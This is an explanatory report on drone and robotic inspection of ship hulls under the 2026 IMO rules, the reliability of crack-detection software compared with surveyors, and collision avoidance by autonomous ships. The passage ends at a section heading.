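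Before the survey starts, the operator has to show that the camera works in the damp, dirt and darkness of that particular tank. The draft provides a colour test card, which someone prints and fixes to the structure. While the drone is flying, the surveyor checks on the screen that fine stripes are distinct, that text is legible down to 1.8 millimetres, and that 25 numbers stand out from their backgrounds. They repeat the test from any other angles the inspection will need.

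The card can reveal a fogged lens or a weak lamp, but it is weaker evidence that a surveyor would see a hairline crack under a film of rust. The drafting group recommended more trials with real equipment. Its members disagreed about the minimum resolution, but slightly preferred 1,280 by 720 pixels. If an image 1,280 pixels wide covers one metre of steel, each pixel covers about 0.8 millimetres, which is wider than many cracks. If it covers a quarter of a metre, each pixel covers about 0.2 millimetres. The pilot's distance from the steel can therefore matter more than the choice of camera.

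A pilot steers the drone, while software can hold it in position and keep it from hitting the structure. The surveyor watches live video and tells the pilot where to go, when to stop and what to look at again. The draft makes this video the main means of inspection. Laser scans and software that recognises cracks may add information, but the firm can't use them to replace the video or justify poor video.

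Inspectors need to know where each image was taken, which is difficult inside a steel tank because satellite navigation doesn't work there and the structural frames look much alike. Some drones use lasers or cameras to work out their position and build a three-dimensional map as they fly. The draft also allows simpler methods, such as labelling the steel or having an operator say the location on the recording. Someone has to check the recorded locations, because listing a crack at frame 72 when it is at frame 71 could send the repair team to an undamaged bracket.

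**Measuring thickness.** Ordinary video can't show how thick a plate is, so a probe has to touch the steel. It sends in a pulse of ultrasound and times the echo from the far side. The thickness is half the echo time multiplied by the speed of sound in steel, roughly 5,900 metres a second:

thickness = speed × time ÷ 2

A 12-millimetre plate returns an echo after about four millionths of a second. The draft specifies readings accurate to 0.1 millimetres, which means timing the echo to within about 34 billionths of a second. Paint adds to the travel time, so many gauges instead measure the time between successive echoes inside the steel.

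The electronics can do that, but a drone has more difficulty pressing a probe squarely against a plate while its propellers stir up the air, and heavy rust may need cleaning off first. The draft therefore requires makers to state in which directions a device can measure, for example upwards against a deck but not down onto a stringer. Where the device can't take a required reading, a technician has to take it by other means during the same survey.

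The surveyor must choose some places at random and examine them without the drone to check its results. If the video shows damage that the surveyor thinks needs attention, the Code requires a traditional survey there.

How much an owner can save depends on what the drone finds. If it finds nothing serious, the ship may need little or no scaffolding. If it finds a suspicious crack high up on a bulkhead, somebody has to go up and look at it, and the owner should arrange for that in advance.

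The firm submits a report with the videos and images, a list of the areas it covered, and the location and dimensions of any damage it found. The surveyor must review and approve the report. A second surveyor can watch the recording later and disagree with the first, which is difficult after a conventional survey that left only notes and a few photographs.

In all of these inspections, a machine moves the camera and may also measure the steel or flag possible defects, but the surveyor decides whether the images are good enough, where to check by hand, and whether the structure passes.

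### When the surveyor stays away

In a remote survey, by contrast, the surveyor doesn't attend. LISCR's *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026), from the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, warns that the new rules do not allow this for close-up surveys, because they were written on the assumption that a surveyor is on board. Image-grading software can process pictures from both remote and attended surveys.

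| | Where the surveyor is | Who or what gathers the images | Who judges the steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote inspection technique | At the ship, watching live | A drone, crawler or climber | The surveyor |
| Remote survey | Somewhere else | Usually the ship's crew | The surveyor, from what the crew send |
| Image-grading software | Either | Any camera | The software suggests a grade and the surveyor decides |

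A surveyor on board who doubts a drone's images can go and look in person, but a remote surveyor depends on whoever holds the camera. That person may be an engineer who has other work to do and whose employer wants the ship to pass.

Classification societies therefore limit which ships qualify. Indian Register of Shipping's *Guidelines on Remote Surveys* (2024) requires a ship seeking a special class notation to have suitable equipment and procedures for training the crew to use it, to complete a sample remote survey satisfactorily, and not to be in any of the society's programmes for ships whose condition needs improving or monitoring.

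Looking at a certificate over a video link is clearly easier than judging a corroded frame, and IMO is working out which checks surveyors can do remotely. DNV's *IMO III 11* reports that an IMO sub-committee finalised guidance on remote surveys in 2025. The next year the sub-committee endorsed a coding system for deciding which individual items a surveyor may check remotely, though the details still need work, according to DNV's *IMO III 12*.

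Remote surveys would have limited benefit for an uncrewed ship because nobody is aboard to carry the camera into a tank. The owner would have to install cameras or robots permanently, or send someone out to the ship.

### What the 2026 rules allow

IMO adopted the amendments as resolution MSC.584(111) on 21 May 2026. They enter into force on 1 January 2028 unless enough governments object by July 2027. Some authorities accepted remote techniques earlier. Singapore's Maritime and Port Authority allowed them under conditions in a 2018 circular, but also kept the requirement to measure thickness (MPA, 2018).

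The classification societies that proposed the change did not present it as a way to do without close-up surveys. In IACS's *Allowing the use of remote inspection techniques* (2024) they described the techniques as support for surveyors. The adopted rules follow this closely, and keep drones away from much of the steel that is most likely to be in poor condition:

- A surveyor may use a remote technique only where the ship has no permanent means of access, such as a built-in walkway.
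- It may not be used in ballast tanks, or other spaces that need a hard protective coating, if the coating is in less than "good" condition. Ballast tanks with soft coatings, or with no hard coating since the ship was built, are also excluded.
- Areas with a significant recorded history of cracks, corrosion or buckling need a conventional survey.
- After the third renewal survey, when a ship is typically about 15 years old, the flag State itself has to agree. A classification society can't give this permission on its behalf.

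The draft guidelines would also rule out areas where an earlier survey found substantial corrosion, like the 13.4-millimetre plate described above, and areas already due for repair.

These limits are sensible while nobody is sure how much drones miss, but they will also make the drones' record hard to interpret. If surveyors mostly fly drones past well-painted steel on younger ships, a long run of surveys without a missed defect could just mean that there were few defects to miss.

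The firms need approval too. A supervisor needs at least two years' experience of inspecting ships' structures, and an operator needs at least one year as an assistant, with five or more assignments. The firm must do a demonstration survey, aboard a ship or in a test environment, before it gets a certificate. The flag State or classification society rechecks the firm at least every three years, and can withdraw the certificate if the firm misuses the equipment or misreports its results.

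Some of these rules changed considerably during drafting. IACS's *Amendments to the 2011 ESP Code* (2024) includes a draft that would have barred remote techniques from any ship with a recorded history of structural defects or damage. IMO narrowed this to the affected areas, so an old repair in one hold does not rule out using a drone in the others. It also tightened the checks by hand, which the draft had left optional. The draft would have let a surveyor who found damage at sea or at anchor set a deadline for a closer look, but the adopted rules for bulk carriers with a single side skin require the traditional survey.

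Governments also disagreed about how to define the technique. One proposal described it as equipment on remotely controlled vehicles or robotic arms that gives the surveyor live video as reliable as a close look. IMO chose a shorter definition, a way to survey structure without the surveyor having direct physical access. According to IMO, the sub-committee handling the text decided in 2025 that the definition didn't need to mention the surveyor's attendance on board. The requirement appears elsewhere in the Code, which puts the work under the surveyor's "continuous direction and control" when an outside firm does it.

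### Who answers for a missed crack?

If a bracket fails six months after a surveyor saw nothing wrong with it in drone footage, the surveyor may have overlooked a visible crack, the pilot may have flown too far away, the firm may have supplied a poor camera, or the authority that approved the camera may have tested it badly.

During the drafting, one member of the group proposed a sentence on legal liability. According to a 2024 IACS report, the sentence would have stated that existing agreements and authorisations between flag States, classification societies, inspection firms and shipowners remain in force when a survey uses a remote technique. The proposal didn't get enough support to go into the Code or the guidelines, but other members wanted to discuss it further, partly because it might affect IMO's separate code for organisations that survey ships for governments.

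The adopted rules for single-skin bulk carriers contain no such sentence. Under these rules, the surveyor directs the inspection, picks the spots to check and approves the report. But the rules don't specify how the parties would share the blame if the surveyor did all that properly and the equipment was at fault. The sentence might not have settled this either, because it would only have referred to contracts that the parties wrote before drones were involved.

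A second disagreement concerned the word "should". The guidelines contain most of the practical detail, such as the required picture quality, but are not mandatory. IACS recorded in 2025 that one delegation objected that a mandatory code relying on optional guidelines invites lenient readings. The adopted Code requires surveys to take the guidelines "into account", so a flag State that accepts a test other than the printed card would not necessarily be breaking the rules.

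IMO also plans to change how surveyors look for cracks in bulk carriers. According to IMO's *Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction (SDC 12), 19-23 January 2026* (2026), the change would add "other equivalent means" to the permitted methods, to bring bulk carriers into line with oil tankers. That wording could allow newer sensors if someone can show they are equivalent. IMO plans to adopt the change in 2028.

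### Pipelines, cables and wind farms

The inspector of an offshore structure may be hundreds of kilometres away from it. An uncrewed surface vessel can follow a pipeline while its sonar maps the seabed. The sonar sends out a fan of sound pulses and calculates distance from the echo times, as the thickness probe does, but using the speed of sound in seawater, about 1,500 metres a second. Where the seabed is too deep for a sharp picture from the surface, an underwater vehicle has to dive closer to it.

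A tethered underwater vehicle sends video up its cable to the vessel, which relays it ashore by satellite or radio. A pilot in a remote operations centre can then stop and turn the camera while the connection lasts. An autonomous underwater vehicle has no cable. It follows a route people programmed beforehand, adjusts its height above the seabed by itself and stores most of its data on board. Radio barely travels through seawater, and sound carries too little data for good live video, so people usually see the full results only after the vehicle surfaces.

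An underwater vehicle also has to track its position without satellite navigation. If its estimated position drifts by 0.1 percent of the distance travelled, it will be ten metres off after ten kilometres, enough to miss a pipe less than a metre wide. A surface vessel can correct the estimate with sound signals, or the vehicle can find the pipe with its own sonar, camera or magnetic sensor and follow it.

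The vehicles look for different things on different structures. Currents can wash away the sand under a pipeline and leave a length of it unsupported, which may vibrate and eventually crack. Anchors and fishing gear can dent or drag the pipeline. A buried power cable is invisible to a camera, so the vehicle detects its magnetic field or uses low-frequency sonar to estimate how deep it lies. Around the foundations of a wind turbine, sonar shows whether the current has scoured a hole in the seabed. Above the water, aerial drones photograph the blades, usually with the rotor stopped.

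Software can do much of the first sorting, such as marking every stretch where a gap shows between pipe and seabed. Analysts ashore then check the marks, discard false ones and compare the data with earlier surveys. An engineer decides whether a hanging section is short enough to leave alone or needs rock placed under it. As with ships, people decide how to act on the evidence machines collect, but the ESP Code, which requires a surveyor on the spot, doesn't apply here. National regulators and the structures' owners set the inspection rules.

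Jobs that require physical contact are harder to do this way. For example, to check a pipeline's protection against corrosion, a vehicle may have to press a probe against bare metal and measure the voltage. Clearing marine growth to expose a weld takes more force. Reach Remote 1 has mostly done work that doesn't require contact.

Delayed review also makes poor images harder to replace. A surveyor in a cargo hold who sees a blurred patch in the drone's video can ask the pilot to fly past again. An analyst who finds a similar blur in an autonomous underwater vehicle's images, perhaps a day after the vehicle surfaced, has to send it back or accept a gap in the record of that stretch of pipe.

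## Do drones and image software find defects as reliably as surveyors?

Judging how reliably a drone, image software or a surveyor finds defects requires knowing how many defects were present, and inspections of working ships rarely reveal that number. An analyst can see that a blurred patch in the footage leaves a gap in the record, but if someone misses a crack in a sharp picture, nobody knows until another inspection finds it or the steel fails.

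"Precision" can also mean several different things. A gauge that reads 11.2 millimetres ten times in a row on a 12-millimetre plate is repeatable but inaccurate. Even with a repeatable and accurate gauge, an inspection may miss a thin spot because nobody put the probe there. Such misses lower the probability of detection, the chance that an inspection finds an existing defect of a given kind and size. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound places that the inspection reports as defective. Rouhan and Schoefs include both probabilities in their work on planning inspections of offshore structures. Either is easy to improve at the expense of the other, since an inspector who reported a crack at every weld would find every cracked weld but also report every sound one as defective.

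### How much do surveyors miss?

For the Ship Structure Committee's *Inspection of Marine Structures* (1996), Laura Demsetz and two colleagues asked experienced tanker inspectors what size of crack they could reliably find. The usual answer was two to three inches (about 50 to 75 millimetres). The researchers then looked at the records of two sister tankers. Inspectors hired by the owner had checked each ship's tanks at sea some months before it was due for repairs, and inspectors checked the tanks again in the shipyard. The study used the shipyard's list of cracks as its benchmark.

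In November 1986, inspectors examined the first ship in the rain and under time pressure. They noted no cracks in the side plating of the two number 3 tanks. The following spring, the shipyard found cracks along the whole length of the ship, including in those tanks. The owner immediately sent inspectors to the sister ship and told them where to look. They reported roughly half of the cracks that the shipyard found about five months later.

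Their success varied greatly within the same ship. On some bulkheads they found nearly every crack, but in the upper part of one tank they found none, although the shipyard later recorded many there that were at least 100 millimetres long. Detection rates were high only for cracks longer than 150 millimetres, at least twice the length inspectors had said they could find.

This doesn't mean that surveyors generally miss half of all cracks. The inspectors at sea were there to estimate how much repair work the ship needed, and may have moved on once they saw that a tank had the expected problem. The shipyard inspection is also an imperfect benchmark. It probably missed some cracks too, which would make the inspectors at sea look better than they were. But some cracks may have formed or grown in the months between the two inspections, and counting those as missed would be unfair to the inspectors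 at sea.

The records also show that people's measurements can be rough. The inspectors at sea recorded six cracks in one tank as each 200 millimetres long. The shipyard measured cracks in the same six places at 30 to 120 millimetres. The study counted all six as successful detections because it matched cracks only by location.

Inspectors also differ from one another. The Ship Structure Committee study describes a nuclear industry trial in which technicians used ultrasound to look for known flaws in test pieces. The best and worst technicians performed very differently, most fell short of the industry's standard, and no single factor explained the differences. An oil industry group that compared inspections of mobile drilling rigs concluded that classification societies were missing, not recording or accepting cracks in many of the rigs. A surveyor may see a small crack, judge it harmless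 and leave it out of the report, and anyone who later compares reports would count it as a miss.

Much of the steel is never properly examined. The US Coast Guard estimated in 1989 that, without scaffolding and good lighting, inspectors in dry dock could adequately examine less than 20 percent of the internal structure of a tanker over 200,000 tons deadweight. A drone that covered much more of the structure could find more defects in total even if it was somewhat worse than a surveyor at recognising each one.

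### Drones against a surveyor

*Recent developments in remote inspections of ship structures* (Poggi, Gaggero and colleagues, 2020) describes a test at the University of Genoa that directly compared a surveyor with a team made up of a robot, its pilot and a ship superintendent. The researchers built a structure seven metres long and four metres high, using steel from old ships that already had cracks, corrosion and pitting, and laid out routes past real defects and markers. The surveyor and the team got very similar results, with only one defect missed, and took about the same time.

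This is encouraging, but one missed defect would mean a 20 percent failure rate if there were five defects and 2 percent if there were fifty. The researchers had also chosen the points that the routes passed, so the trial tested recognising defects more than searching for them. On a real ship, deciding where to look is a large part of the job, as the two tankers showed.

The trial also exposed problems with teamwork. Pilots often didn't know the names of a ship's structural parts, and a surveyor who looked only at the screen could lose track of where the robot was. Crawlers had trouble climbing over the stiffeners that run across most ship plating, and some never reached the point they were supposed to inspect.

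Poggi and colleagues point out that robots generally carry the same thickness sensors as human technicians, so individual readings should have similar errors. The results can still differ if a robot takes more readings per square metre, averages them differently, or misses the intended spot. *Autonomous Aerial Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) describes a drone that presses an ultrasonic probe against a steel air duct and aims to place it within centimetres of a chosen point. On badly pitted steel, a few centimetres can separate a deep pit from nearly sound metal, so two accurate gauges aimed at the same point can give very different readings. A fair trial on a ship would have to measure errors in both position and thickness.

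More recent trials on ships have focused on navigating the drone around the tank. *Semantics-aware Predictive Inspection Path Planning* (2025) compared three ways of planning a collision-tolerant drone's route through the ballast tanks of two oil tankers. One measure was how much of the structure's surface the drone covered. To measure this, the researchers built reference surfaces from scan data because they had no independent model of the tanks.

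An inspector can cover a surface without finding all the defects on it. *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked the gaze of eight people inspecting a bridge. People who covered similar areas documented different numbers of defects. The researchers counted the defects that each person had apparently looked at separately from those the person had photographed, because an inspector can look at a crack without recognising it as damage. Similarly, a drone's flight log can show that its camera pointed at a cracked bracket, but not whether the surveyor watching the video noticed the crack.

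Large trials are rare partly because they are expensive. Test pieces need realistic flaws, and the organisers need enough inspectors and types of equipment to represent those in the field. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) notes doubts that an affordable trial can cover all this variation, which makes computer simulation an attractive alternative. A simulation can vary the lighting or the camera cheaply, but someone still has to check its predictions against real inspections.

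### From a photograph to a grade

Image software learns from examples. People label a large set of photographs by drawing boxes around cracks or colouring in rusty areas. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, then processes the photographs repeatedly, and a training procedure changes the numbers to bring the network's output closer to the labels. Developers keep some photographs out of training to test the network afterwards.

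To detect corrosion, the software usually assigns every pixel to a category such as rust or sound paint, a method called segmentation. DNV has described a system that marks areas of corrosion and damaged coating, then grades the coating as good, fair or poor according to how many pixels are affected.

The grade therefore depends partly on how much steel the photograph covers. A rust patch of 200 square centimetres fills 2 percent of a photograph that covers one square metre. If the drone moves closer and photographs only a quarter of a square metre, the same patch fills 8 percent. DNV planned to add a depth sensor to measure real dimensions, which would help. Even then, area is an imperfect guide to damage, because rusty water can stain a large area of sound paint and a deep pit may fill only a few pixels.

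A wrong grade could also allow a drone survey of a ballast tank that the 2026 limits should exclude. This would happen if software graded a fair coating as good and the surveyor accepted the grade.

Underwater video often needs filtering before software assesses it. *An interpretable approach to automating the assessment of biofouling in video footage* (2025) describes software for assessing the plants and animals that grow on hulls. A first model removes footage in which no hull is visible, so that a second doesn't assess open water. This saves work, but if the first model wrongly rejects a murky picture of the hull, the second never assesses it.

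Labels also limit what the software can learn. If the people who labelled the photographs overlooked a hairline crack, the network learns to treat it as sound steel. A test that uses labels from the same people will then count this mistake as a correct answer.

Marine Link's *Remote Survey is the New End-Game* (2023) stated that DNV's corrosion and crack software was already comparable to human surveyors at detecting defects in images. The article gave no test scores or number of images, so readers cannot tell how closely the software matched the surveyors. The comparison also covered only images, whereas a surveyor in the tank can learn more by moving the torch or scraping the steel.

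### What a test on bridges found

Better figures come from steel bridges, where inspectors also look for cracks in painted plates and welds. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, used 6,163 photographs from routine inspections. They tested their software on 239 photographs in which marks on the steel showed the crack's length, and kept these out of the training data.

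The software draws a box around each suspected crack and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers set it to report anything that scored above 0.01, because they considered a missed crack much worse than a false alarm. At that setting it missed 10 percent of the cracks and produced false alarms in 20 percent of the images.

They then fitted a curve to the results to estimate the probability of detection, *P*, for a crack *a* millimetres long:

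*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.890 − 0.858 ln *a*))

For comparison, they used two existing curves for human visual inspection. One comes from a recommendation by DNV, then called DNV GL, and rests on both data and expert opinion. The other comes from trials by Campbell and colleagues, in which inspectors typically worked at arm's length. Putting some crack lengths into the three formulas gives these results:

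| Crack length | Software | Inspectors, DNV GL curve | Inspectors, Campbell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 71% | 41% | 50% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 57% | 62% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 72% | 81% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 79% | 92% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 88% | Over 99% |

The software has a clear advantage for short cracks. For long cracks, it does better than the DNV GL curve but worse than Campbell's. Campbell's trials included no cracks longer than about 137 millimetres, so the last two figures in Campbell's column are extrapolations. Kompanets and colleagues suggest that people rarely miss a very long crack, whereas software may misclassify it as background.

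Longer cracks are usually more dangerous, so the researchers also simulated inspections of large groups of cracks and added up the length that each method missed. In one simulation, where the cracks averaged 118 millimetres, the software missed 9 percent of the total length, compared with 12 percent for inspectors on the Campbell curve and 22 percent on the DNV GL curve. When the cracks averaged 372 millimetres, the software missed about 4 percent, compared with 2 percent on the Campbell curve and 9 percent on the DNV GL curve.

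The comparison probably favours the software. An inspector had already found and marked every crack in the 239 test photographs, so the test couldn't include cracks that inspectors had missed. In some cases the inspector had also scraped off paint to expose the ends of the crack. The marks might have helped the software, because some of its training photographs had similar marks. The human curves came from other inspections, where people had to find the cracks for themselves.

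The scoring was also fairly generous about location. The software got credit if at least 80 percent of its box lay inside the box a person had drawn, even if its box covered only a small part of the crack. That standard is reasonable for a system that directs an inspector to a suspicious place, but meeting it doesn't show that the software can measure a crack's length.

Camera distance made a difference too. The number of pixels per millimetre, *r*, depends on the angle that one pixel covers, *θ* (in radians), and on the distance to the steel, *d* (in millimetres):

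*r* = 1 ÷ (*θ* × *d*)

A drone camera whose pixels each cover 0.000125 radians captures about 2.7 pixels per millimetre from three metres away. The researchers found that detection improved with resolution, and that this camera would do better than conventional inspection at distances of up to three metres, except on longer cracks, where the two were comparable.

A sharper camera may not help by itself, however, because the software resized every image so that its longer side was 1,500 pixels. The largest photographs were 4,608 pixels wide, so they lost about two-thirds of their resolution in each direction before the network analysed them. Cutting a large photograph into smaller tiles would keep the detail, but the tiles would take longer to process and could produce more false alarms.

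### A different ship, a dirty tank

Good results on one set of photographs may not carry over to another ship. The bridge researchers assigned photographs to training or testing individually, so pictures of the same bridge could be in both sets. To find out how well software works on an unfamiliar ship, developers would have to test it on ships that don't appear in the training data. The most common false alarm in the bridge test was a dark line that looked like a crack, and the many weld seams, plate edges and shadows in a ship's tank could cause the same error.

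Poor lighting and dirt can cause both people and software to miss defects. The inspectors who found no side cracks in the first tanker noted a lot of mud at the levels where the shipyard later found cracks. A drone's propellers can raise dust in front of its camera, and its movement can blur the picture in poor light. In murky water, suspended particles reflect light from the vehicle's lamp back into the lens, so a brighter lamp can make the image worse. Researchers have assembled underwater photographs of damage at known levels of murkiness and light, which let developers measure how quickly their software's performance drops as conditions worsen.

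Cracks can also be too narrow to see. In Swedish tests on nuclear reactor parts, cracks more than 0.04 millimetres wide were easy to detect on video, but inspectors found those narrower than 0.02 millimetres at most a fifth of the time. Width is therefore important, but most detection curves use crack length instead. A long crack that is tightly closed when the ship is empty may be harder to see than a short one that is wide open.

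An ordinary photograph can't show a crack that lies entirely under intact paint or rust scale. Sometimes a line of rust reveals the crack, but otherwise someone has to clean the steel or use another method, such as ultrasound or magnetic testing. A photograph also can't show how thick a plate is. The 13.4-millimetre plate from the earlier example could look the same from the front after wearing down to 12.5 millimetres, which is too thin to pass. Better software would not solve either problem, because the image doesn't contain the information.

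### Two thousand panels

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an inspection covers 2,000 steel panels, of which 40 are defective. Method A detects 60 percent of the defective panels and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the sound ones. Method B detects 90 percent of the defective panels but raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the sound ones.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
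| Defective panels found | 24 | 36 |
| Defective panels missed | 16 | 4 |
| Sound panels flagged | About 20 | 196 |
| Share of flags that are real | 55% | 16% |

Method B misses a quarter as many defects as Method A, but about five out of six of its flags are false. There are 49 sound panels for every defective one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false flags. Software developers call the share of flags that are real "precision", and by this measure Method A is much more precise.

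"Accuracy", the share of all panels judged correctly, is even more misleading here. Method A scores 98 percent and Method B 90 percent, but passing every panel without inspecting it would also score 98 percent. Kompanets and colleagues cite a study of concrete bridges in which software was about 90 percent accurate but mistook most surface irregularities for cracks.

A human reviewer can remove many of the false alarms. If checking each flag takes five minutes, Method A needs less than four hours of review and Method B more than 19. Checking is much more expensive if it requires scaffolding. An owner might still prefer Method B, because one missed crack could cost more than several days of checking.

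The reviewer will also make mistakes. Suppose they reject 95 percent of the false alarms and confirm 90 percent of the real defects. With Method B, they cut the false alarms from 196 to about 10 but also dismiss about four real defects, so the inspection finds 32 of the 40 instead of 36. With Method A, it finds about 22.

Whether a reviewer confirms 90 percent may depend on how often the flags are real. In a laboratory experiment modelled on baggage screening, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when fewer than 1 percent did. Software could help because 16 percent of the panels flagged by Method B are defective, compared with 2 percent of all panels. But a reviewer who has just dismissed 20 false alarms may only glance at the next flag, and one who trusts the software too much may accept whatever it reports.

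A reviewer who looks only at flagged images can't find a defect that the software didn't flag. Method B leaves four defective panels among 1,768 unflagged ones, and Method A leaves 16 among about 1,956. Reviewing the flagged images twice or hiring a better reviewer wouldn't change either number.

Random checks of the unflagged panels can help show how good a method is. If a surveyor examines 100 of them and recognises every defect, the chance of finding at least one missed defect is about 57 percent with Method A and 21 percent with Method B. A single check that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable, and even a check that finds a missed defect would leave most of the missed defects undiscovered. Collecting results from many ships would be more useful.

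The surveyor could instead watch all the video first, and the software could then point out places they had passed over. In one bridge study that Kompanets and colleagues cite, an inspector found 60 percent of cracks when working alone and 90 percent with help from software. If a surveyor found 60 percent of the 40 defective panels, Method B's software found 90 percent, and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only one or two.

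Image software and a surveyor watching the same video would often miss the same defects, because poor images make the work harder for both. For example, if rust scale hid the cracks in three of the four panels that Method B missed, the surveyor would miss those three too, and someone would have to clean the steel to find the cracks.

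## How does a ship navigate without an officer on the bridge, and how well does it do so?

Navigation software cannot plan around a fishing boat it has not detected. An inspector who misses a crack may find it at the next survey, but a ship could hit an undetected boat within ten minutes. Once the software has detected every ship nearby, working out how to avoid them takes fairly simple arithmetic, but choosing a manoeuvre that their crews will expect and understand is harder.

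### From radar echo to rudder

Every few seconds, navigation software gathers sensor data, combines them into a picture of the traffic, predicts where each ship is going, chooses a manoeuvre if there is a risk of collision, and steers. The Japanese classification society ClassNK checks the main parts of this cycle separately as well as the complete system, according to Yamada's (山田) presentation on its reviews, *MEGURI2040においてNKが実施した審査・検査の概要*.

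Radar measures the distance and bearing of other vessels, even in darkness and fog, but small wooden or plastic boats return a weak echo. Cameras help show what kind of vessel each one is. Large ships also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over the automatic identification system (AIS). Many small boats don't carry AIS, and a ship broadcasts the wrong position if its positioning equipment is wrong. The software gets its own ship's position from satellite navigation and its heading from a compass.

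The software then has to work out which reports belong to the same vessel and combine them. Say radar puts a ship 5,000 metres away with a typical error of 50 metres, and AIS puts it at 5,060 metres with a typical error of 20 metres. A common method weights each report by one divided by the square of its error. AIS gets about 86 percent of the weight, and the combined estimate is about 5,052 metres. The software repeats this as new reports arrive to produce a track, a running estimate of the ship's position, course and speed. If it matches reports incorrectly, it can merge two fishing boats into one track or split one ship into two tracks.

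To predict a collision, the simplest method assumes that every ship will hold its course and speed. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, then:

time to closest approach: *t* = −(**r** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²

closest distance: *d* = |**r** + **v***t*|

For example, a ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another ship, four nautical miles east and four north of it, is heading west at 12 knots. With the eastward part first, the second ship's relative position **r** is (4, 4) and its relative velocity **v** is (−12, −12). The dot product **r** · **v** is the product of the eastward parts plus the product of the northward parts, which is −96. The square of the relative speed is 288. The time to closest approach is therefore 96 ÷ 288 hours, or 20 minutes, and the distance at that time is zero, so the ships will collide.

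If the first ship turns 45 degrees to starboard (right), its velocity becomes about 8.5 knots east and 8.5 north. The relative velocity changes to (−20.5, −8.5), and the ships now pass about 2.2 nautical miles apart. The same formulas give the results of other choices:

| What the first ship does | Closest approach, minutes from now | Closest distance, nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its course | 20 | 0 |
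| Turns 45° to starboard now | 14 | 2.2 |
| Turns 45° to starboard in 10 minutes | 17 | 1.1 |
| Turns 45° to starboard in 15 minutes | 19 | 0.5 |
| Turns 45° to port (left) now | 34 | 2.2 |

These figures assume an instant turn. A heavy ship takes time to respond to its rudder, so waiting costs more than the table shows.

The software compares the results with limits its designers chose. It might treat any ship that will pass within a mile in the next 20 minutes as a risk. A wide limit would make the ship turn constantly in busy water, but a narrow one leaves little room for measurement errors. In the example, a five-degree error in the other ship's measured course could make the collision look like a quarter-mile miss.

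A component called the planner chooses the manoeuvre. It typically simulates many turns and speed changes and rejects any that would break a rule or lead to shallow water or another ship. It might then pick the remaining option that keeps the ship closest to its route. A controller moves the rudder and adjusts the engine, and the next round of sensor data shows whether the ship is responding.

The Japan Ship Technology Research Association (JSTRA) studied how remote operators think while monitoring a training ship from a university campus, as part of the safety assessment it runs for Japan's autonomous ship programme. JSTRA's *MEGURI2040 に係る安全性評価 2024 年度成果報告書 概要版* (2025) found that the operators predicted the movements of many ships at once, and looked again or revised a prediction when necessary, rather than going straight from noticing a ship to predicting, deciding and acting.

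### Why the collision rules are hard to program

The table gives the same passing distance for turns to port and starboard. But the turn to port takes the ship across the other's bow, which ships should avoid where possible under COLREG. When two ships under engine power cross within sight of each other, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear, and the second ship should normally hold its course and speed. A programmer can write this as a rule about angles.

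Much of the rest of COLREG is harder to convert into code. It requires ships to act "in ample time", pass at a "safe distance" and observe "good seamanship", but gives no numbers for these. A one-mile gap may be generous near a busy port and uncomfortably small in open ocean.

Even experienced captains disagree about what is acceptable. *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) describes how JSTRA had captains and other experts judge the planners for four Japanese ships. The assessors took good seamanship to mean navigation that doesn't put nearby crewed ships in danger. One developer asked the organisers to avoid situations in which experts disagreed about the same result. The request is understandable, since a developer can't program to two standards at once, but the disagreement may accurately reflect what the rule means.

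The crossing rule applies only when ships are in sight of one another, which COLREG defines as each being able to observe the other visually. In fog, neither ship is assigned to hold its course. Both must take avoiding action if they are getting too close, and they should generally not turn to port for a ship ahead. Software therefore has to determine how far people can see as well as where the other ship is. If a ship's infrared camera detects another ship through haze and its software treats the two as in sight, the first ship might hold its course and wait for the other to give way, while an officer on the other ship who sees only a radar echo would be following the fog rules.

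COLREG mostly sets out duties between two ships, and these can conflict when a ship meets several others at once. It might have to turn for a vessel approaching from starboard while holding its course for another approaching from port. Kokubun lists planner behaviour that captains would fail, such as trying to pass between two oncoming ships, or avoiding the first ship in a way that leaves less room to avoid the second. A planner can also avoid the first ship correctly and then steer into the path of the second while returning to its original course.

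The other ship may also be running a different company's software. Kokubun expects crewed and autonomous ships to be equally common by 2040, and thinks developers will have to standardise their planners' manoeuvres. Crews would then need to steer the same way as the autonomous ships around them. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) point out in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that nearby seafarers can find neural networks' decisions difficult to understand or predict. If a planner makes a safe but unusual turn, an officer on another ship could respond by doing something dangerous.

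Under COLREG, if the ship that should give way doesn't, the other ship may act once this becomes apparent, and must act once the first can no longer prevent the collision alone. COLREG doesn't define either point in minutes or miles. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) tested a navigation system based on a language model in a simulated head-on encounter, where both ships should turn to starboard. The other ship kept going straight. The system turned to starboard and avoided a collision, but by only 0.16 nautical miles (about 300 metres), which is less than the length of the largest container ships. One simulated encounter can't show how often the system would avoid a collision when another ship breaks the rules.

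**Signals and radio.** Officers sometimes call each other by radio to agree on how to pass, and they have to understand each other despite noise and unfamiliar accents. Ships also signal with lights, horns and black shapes hung from a mast. Two black balls, one above the other, mean the ship can't manoeuvre as the rules require.

During work on Japan's safety standard, a committee member questioned whether an autonomous ship needs light signals if its infrared camera works as well at night as in the daytime. The transport ministry (MLIT) replied in *自動運航船安全基準の修正案* that the ship's system must still be able to recognise them. A ship can use a flashing light to signal what it is about to do, which other ships may need to know even if an infrared image shows them where it is.

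### How Japan tested its planners

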